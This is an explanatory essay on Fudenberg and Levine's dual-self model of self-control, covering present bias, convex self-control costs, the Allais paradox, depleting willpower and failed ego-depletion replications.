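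Fudenberg and Levine's solution was a short-run self that looks ahead but discounts faster than the long-run self. The long-run self discounts at a rate of ρ a year and the short-run self at ρ + η, where η is its extra impatience. Equivalently, each short-run self lives for a random time, 1/η years on average, and cares only about utility during its own life. In this version, forgone utility includes future utility, discounted at the short-run self's rate. The short-run self naively assumes that nobody will use self-control in future.

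Suppose someone can have a reward worth 1 now or one worth c after t years. By waiting, the short-run self forgoes 1 − c × e^(−(ρ+η)t). With a linear cost, the person is indifferent when

1 = c × e^(−ρt) − γ(1 − c × e^(−(ρ+η)t))

Solving for c and finding how fast it grows with t gives the implied interest rate at delay t:

ρ + ηγe^(−ηt) / (1 + γe^(−ηt))

The rate starts at ρ + ηγ/(1 + γ) and falls smoothly to ρ. At short delays, the short-run self still cares about the reward, so a further wait has to satisfy it as well. After a long delay it hardly cares either way, and only the long-run self's patience matters. (Fudenberg and Levine's published formula leaves out the denominator, so it is accurate only at long delays. They also scale the cost differently: γ here is their constant Γ multiplied by (ρ + η)/ρ.)

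The table compares Myerson and Green's rates with this formula when ρ is 7 percent, η is 100 percent and γ is 1.

| Delay | Implied by people's answers | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Now to 1 week | 132% | 57% |
| 1 week to 1 month | 82% | 56% |
| 1 to 6 months | 41% | 50% |
| 6 months to 1 year | 43% | 39% |
| 1 to 3 years | 26% | 20% |
| 3 to 5 years | 8% | 9% |
| 5 to 10 years | 9% | 7% |
| 10 to 25 years | 7% | 7% |

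The formula fits discount rates fairly well after the first month but underestimates the very high rates before it. A larger η would raise the early rates but make the rate fall too quickly over the following years.

In Harris and Laibson's quasi-hyperbolic model, the average discount rate also falls smoothly if the present lasts for a random time instead of shrinking to an instant. The two models' discount functions are identical if β = 1/(1 + γ) and the present lasts as long on average as a short-run self lives, so we cannot distinguish the models by observing choices between one reward now and another later.

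The forward-looking self also corrects an odd prediction about commitment. In the 2006 model, committing one period before a temptation takes almost no self-control, while committing in the same period is no easier than resisting, whether a period lasts a minute or a year. In the 2012 model, committing gets steadily harder as the temptation approaches. It also explains why a bottle of wine at home is harder to resist than a single offer of a drink, since the offer has to be refused only once but the bottle is still there the next day. With very short periods and a linear self-control cost, the cost of refusing the bottle forever is (ρ + η)/ρ times that of refusing the offer once, or about 15 times with the numbers in the table. Someone may therefore turn down the offer but open the bottle.

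### How long the present lasts

The numbers that roughly fit Myerson and Green's data imply that a short-run self lives for a year on average. This is hard to reconcile with Fudenberg and Levine's work on pocket cash, where the short-run self's horizon is about a day to a week. It also conflicts with the research that Laibson and Maxted review, which finds sharp discounting over minutes to days, with β often below 0.9. If the present ended within days, the implied interest rate would already be close to ρ after a month, and present bias could not explain a rate of 41 percent between one and six months.

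O'Donoghue and Rabin think that nearly all the bias is towards right now, and that the quasi-hyperbolic form captures it better than a smooth hyperbola. They point to experiments that delay even the earliest payment. Some find little departure from exponential discounting, as one would expect if the bias applies only to the present. They concede that few studies compare the different forms directly.

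Much of the disagreement may come from using money in experiments, since people need not spend it when they receive it. O'Donoghue and Rabin cite an experiment by Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger that tested for present bias with both money and unpleasant work, and found it only for the work. Myerson and Green used hypothetical sums of money, so the gradual decline they found is weak evidence about the shape of present bias, for either model.

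## Rising costs of self-control: cognitive load, risk and willpower

With a convex cost, each further unit of restraint costs more than the last, so resisting a temptation twice as strong is more than twice as hard. Fudenberg and Levine preferred a convex cost to a linear one mainly because of evidence that self-control draws on a limited mental resource that people also need for other tasks.

In 1999 Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin gave 165 students a number of either two or seven digits to memorise and sent them one at a time to another room to recall it. Remembering seven digits imposed more cognitive load, or extra mental work, than remembering two. On the way, each student chose between chocolate cake and fruit salad from a cart. With real desserts on the cart, 63 percent of the students with seven digits chose cake, compared with 41 percent of those with two. With photographs instead,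 the figures were 42 and 45 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. In a follow-up with 69 students and real desserts, load affected only the more impulsive half, of whom 84 percent chose cake with seven digits and 40 percent with two. Just under 40 percent of the other students chose cake under either load.

Fudenberg and Levine add cognitive load to foregone utility before calculating the cost of self-control. If that cost were linear, remembering a number would add the same amount to the cost of each dessert and would not change anyone's choice. If it is convex, load raises the cost of further restraint and can lead a person to choose cake they would otherwise have resisted.

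The cake experiment does not prove that the cost is convex, because a linear cost would fit the results equally well if γ rose with load. Fudenberg and Levine find the linear version unsatisfactory because, if memorising a number makes restraint harder, restraint itself should make further restraint harder too. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

### How an uneaten dessert changes the choice

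With a convex cost, a person's choice can also depend on options they don't take. Suppose someone can choose broccoli, frozen yogurt or ice cream. The first row of the table includes all later effects on health, and only the second row matters to the short-run self. The convex cost is foregone utility squared, and the linear cost has a γ of 3.

| | Broccoli | Yogurt | Ice cream |
|---|---|---|---|
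| Value before self-control cost | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Short-run utility | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Convex cost, no ice cream on offer | 30 − 9 = 21 | 20 | – |
| Convex cost, ice cream on offer | 30 − 36 = −6 | 20 − 9 = 11 | 0 |
| Linear cost, no ice cream on offer | 30 − 9 = 21 | 20 | – |
| Linear cost, ice cream on offer | 30 − 18 = 12 | 20 − 9 = 11 | 0 |

With a convex cost of self-control, the person picks broccoli over yogurt but switches to yogurt when ice cream is also available. Resisting the ice cream completely has become too hard, so they compromise. With a linear cost, adding ice cream lowers the value of both broccoli and yogurt by 9, so the person sticks with broccoli. Cognitive load can have the same effect as the ice cream when the cost is convex. If remembering a number counts as 1 unit of foregone utility, broccoli is worth 30 − 16 = 14 and yogurt 20 − 1 = 19, so the person chooses yogurt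 even with no ice cream on offer.

A convex cost of self-control violates Gul and Pesendorfer's independence axiom, which a linear cost satisfies. Under this axiom, a person who prefers one menu to another should still prefer it after both are mixed with the same third menu in a lottery. This implies that the person's choice should not depend on how likely they are to receive what they choose.

Suppose the person chooses from all three desserts but gets their choice only with probability p, and otherwise gets nothing. Broccoli is then worth 30p − 36p² and yogurt 20p − 9p². At p = 1 the person chooses yogurt, but if p is below about 0.37 they choose broccoli. As p falls, broccoli's advantage before self-control costs shrinks in proportion to p, but its extra self-control cost shrinks faster, in proportion to p².

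Other theorists have since worked out axioms for costs of this kind. In 2010 Jawwad Noor and Norio Takeoka weakened the independence axiom to allow convex costs. Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Daisuke Nakajima and Emre Ozdenoren later axiomatised an extreme case, in which resisting temptation has no cost up to a fixed limit on willpower and is impossible beyond it.

### Unlikely rewards are easier to resist

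The same reasoning applies to rewards at different dates. A reward that may never arrive is less tempting, so the marginal cost of self-control (the cost of one more unit of restraint) is lower, and the person is more likely to do what the long-run self prefers. Fudenberg and Levine found support for this in a 1995 experiment by Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma. Subjects chose between hypothetical payments worth about $175 and, four weeks later, $192. When the smaller payment was immediate and both were certain, 82 percent took it. When both payments were delayed by another 26 weeks, only 37 percent did, which is the usual preference reversal. When the payments kept their original dates but each had only a 50 percent chance of being paid, 39 percent took the smaller one, almost the same share as with the 26-week delay.

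Quasi-hyperbolic discounting cannot explain Keren and Roelofsma's results, because halving the probabilities of both payments halves their values and does not change their ranking. A linear self-control cost fails for the same reason. A convex cost can explain them, but other theories can too, so the results do not show that self-control costs are convex. Yoram Halevy proposed in 2008 that people give special weight to certainty and that no delayed reward is quite certain, since a person might not live to collect it. On this account, an immediate reward loses its special appeal if it becomes delayed or risky.

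### The Allais and common-ratio paradoxes

Convex costs can also explain two puzzles about risk. Maurice Allais described one of them in 1953. A person chooses between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11 percent chance of $1 million and a 10 percent chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain $1 million in the first choice and the 10 percent chance of $5 million in the second. The second choice is the same as the first, except that both options have lost an 89 percent chance of $1 million. Expected utility theory, in which people weight the utility of each outcome by its probability, therefore requires them to choose the safer option both times or the riskier one both times.

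In the common-ratio paradox, multiplying the chances of winning by the same fraction changes which option people prefer. Manel Baucells and Franz Heukamp gave 221 people a choice between €9 for certain and an 80 percent chance of €12, and 58 percent chose the €9. When the choice was between a 10 percent chance of €9 and an 8 percent chance of €12, only 22 percent chose the €9 option.

In the dual-self model, the short-run self is more averse to risk because it wants to spend any prize at once, whereas the long-run self can spread a large prize over a lifetime. Taking the riskier gamble can therefore require self-control. In the common-ratio problem, cutting the chances of winning to a tenth also cuts the riskier gamble's long-run advantage to a tenth, but the extra self-control cost falls to less than a tenth.

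In the Allais paradox, choosing the riskier option sacrifices about the same amount of short-run utility in both choices, but the person is already using different amounts of self-control. Someone who is certain to get a million has to stop themselves from spending it all. Suppose that this takes 10 units of forgone utility and that taking the gamble would add 1 more. If the cost of self-control is the square of the utility forgone, the extra unit adds 11² − 10² = 21 to the cost. If they have only an 11 percent chance of the million, planning to save it takes 1.1 units, and the extra unit adds 2.1² − 1.1² = 3.2. They may well accept an added cost of 3.2 to take the gamble, but not 21.

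*An Approximate Dual-Self Model and Paradoxes of Choice under Risk* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) confirms that a linear cost cannot produce either paradox, because the person then ranks gambles by expected utility. Convex costs still rule out some patterns of choice, such as taking the gamble in Allais's first choice and the safer option in the second, a combination experimenters rarely see.

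The model also predicts that some people will prefer to let chance choose between a riskier gamble and a safe option. The gamble may require too much self-control, while the safe option may require less than they could easily exercise, so a random mixture of the two can be better than either. Expected utility theory rules out this preference. In a 1994 experiment by Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho, 20 percent of the MBA students said they preferred a mixture to both of its components. But 16 percent preferred both components to the mixture, which the model could explain only if each additional bit of self-control were easier than the last.

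Delay should remove the paradoxes if the prizes arrive beyond the short-run self's horizon, since they would no longer tempt it. Baucells and Heukamp tested this by paying prizes three months later. With this delay, 43 percent of people chose the safe option when it was certain and 21 percent chose it when it was unlikely, so the gap narrowed from 36 percentage points to 22. To explain the remaining gap, the short-run self in the 2006 model would have to live for more than three months. The short-run self in the 2012 model is forward-looking, which allows the effect to fade gradually, but it would still need a horizon far longer than a day or a week.

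Even the partial effect is uncertain. In 2005 Bethany Weber and Gretchen Chapman did not find that uncertainty weakens the pull of immediate rewards or that delay weakens the two paradoxes. Fudenberg and Levine note that the study's sample was very small and leave the question to further research.

### Fitting the numbers

Fudenberg and Levine wanted to know whether a single set of plausible numbers could fit several experiments. They estimated the short-run self's risk aversion from laboratory gambles for real money, combined it with typical incomes, and then calculated how costly self-control would have to be to produce the paradoxes. Most of the data fit an annual interest rate of 1 to 7 percent, a one-day horizon and a short-run relative risk aversion of about 2. (Logarithmic utility corresponds to 1, and higher numbers mean more aversion to risk.)

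The main difficulty is the cost of self-control, which determines how much of a windfall a person spends before they start saving. For someone with the median income of $28,000 and $40 in pocket cash, a version of the Allais paradox with prizes of about $2,400 implies that they start saving once their spending that day reaches about $340. The original version, with prizes in the millions, implies about $174,000. A 1983 study of real windfalls put the cutoff at 10 percent of annual income, or $2,800. Fudenberg and Levine concede that no single quadratic cost function fits both versions of the paradox, and that such a wide range of cutoffs is hard to reconcile with one person's behaviour. They suggest that logarithmic utility may be a poor guide to how people value millions of dollars.

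The model also fails at very low stakes. If every prize is smaller than the person's pocket cash, they spend whatever they win, so the long-run self has no reason to overrule the short-run self and there should be no Allais paradox. Raymond Battalio and colleagues found the paradox in 1990 with prizes between 12 cents and $18. Michael Burke and colleagues later found that using real payments reduced its frequency from 36 to 8 percent, so it is unclear how much of an effect there is to explain.

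### Willpower that runs down and recovers

Convex costs create a problem with timing. Suppose refusing a dessert means giving up 3 units of utility, and the cost of self-control is the square of the utility given up in a period. Refusing two desserts at once costs 6² = 36, but refusing one this period and another the next costs only 9 + 9 = 18. The modeller chooses the length of a period, so a gap of a microsecond between the offers could halve the cost of refusing them.

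Fudenberg and Levine solved this problem in 2012 by treating willpower as a stock that carries over between periods. They built on a model by Ozdenoren, Stephen Salant and Dan Silverman in which willpower never recovers. In the simplest version of Fudenberg and Levine's model, each unit of forgone utility uses up one unit of willpower, and the stock regains a fixed fraction of its shortfall every period. The self-control cost is the value of the other uses of willpower that the person gives up. Each unit is worth more when less remains, so this cost is higher after recent restraint. The cost of refusing two desserts a microsecond apart is now practically the same as that of refusing them together, because the stock has no time to recover. If accepting only one is best, the person should accept the second, when their willpower is already low.

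The stock of willpower matters when a person faces several temptations in succession, or one that persists, unless every part of the process is linear. It makes no difference to a single decision by someone whose willpower is full, because an ordinary self-control cost can be chosen to give the same result.

Suppose a bottle of wine tempts someone every evening until they drink it. Drinking it will harm them later, and postponing that harm by an evening is worth 6 to them. Willpower does not recover, and the cost of holding out rises from 1 on the first evening to 3, 5 and 7 on the next three. They hold out for three evenings and drink the wine on the fourth. Even though they can foresee this from the start, holding out is worthwhile because each evening's delay is worth more than the willpower it uses.

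This behaviour is the best plan in the model, though it might look like a failure to predict one's own weakness. If willpower recovered fully overnight, every evening would be alike and the person would drink the wine immediately or never. Fudenberg and Levine show that, with partial recovery and very short periods, people resist sufficiently harmful temptations forever, give in to mild ones at once, and resist those in between for a while before giving in.

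People may also resist for a while and then pay to remove the temptation. Daniel Houser and colleagues observed such delays in a 2010 experiment where subjects could pay to lose access to a web browser while they worked. But the instructions did not specify when subjects would have further chances to remove the browser, so the delays may have had another cause.

### Does using self-control deplete it?

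The willpower stock is based on work by the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues, who reported in 1998 that exerting self-control on one task makes people worse at controlling themselves on the next, an effect psychologists call ego depletion. Gerhardt, Schildberg-Hörisch and Willrodt (2017), in *Does self-control depletion affect risk attitudes?*, cite a 2010 review of 198 studies that found a substantial average effect of 0.62 standard deviations. A 2014 reanalysis produced lower estimates after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects.

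Large coordinated replications then found almost no effect. In 2016 Martin Hagger and colleagues tested more than 2,000 people in 23 laboratories and estimated an effect of 0.04 standard deviations. In 2021 Kathleen Vohs and colleagues tested about 3,500 people in 36 laboratories and estimated 0.06. Neither estimate differed significantly from zero. FORRT's *Self-Regulatory Strength and Consumers' Relinquishment of Decision Control*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports a failed 2025 replication of an earlier depletion study. Dessert choices in the replication showed no trend between conditions.

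These results undermine the 2012 model's assumption that restraint makes the next temptation harder to resist, and therefore its explanation of why people hold out and then give in. Willpower could still run down if it recovered within the few minutes between laboratory tasks. That would solve the timing problem and fit the replications, but the model would no longer predict that someone holds out for several evenings before opening the wine. The explanations of the Allais paradox and of Keren and Roelofsma's results are less affected because they concern single decisions. They require the marginal cost of restraint to rise as a person uses more of it at once, but they don't require restraint to have a lasting effect. Results that use a linear cost do not depend on depletion.

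The model also predicts that depleted people will be more averse to risk, at least for stakes in a certain range. Gerhardt and colleagues chose stakes to suit the model and tested this on 308 people. Some of them first did a standard depletion task. The depleted group was no more averse to risk than the others and, if anything, slightly less. Checks suggested that the task had depleted them, and the sample was large enough to detect a fairly modest effect.

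Cognitive load seems to make people more cautious. Fudenberg and Levine discuss an experiment on Chilean high-school students by Daniel Benjamin, Sebastian Brown and Jesse Shapiro. Without load, 70 percent of students chose an even chance of 650 pesos (about a dollar) or nothing over a certain 250 pesos. With seven digits to remember, only 24 percent did. When the gamble was instead an even chance of 200 or 300 pesos, load made little difference. The groups were small, with between 13 and 22 students each. The dual-self model can reproduce these results, but only if its parameters are chosen very precisely.

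Gerhardt and colleagues cite three studies, including the published version of the Chilean one, that found more risk aversion under cognitive load. They doubt that the dual-self model explains this, since in at least one of the studies the stakes were probably too small for the model to predict any effect. Load may instead affect choices by occupying people's attention.
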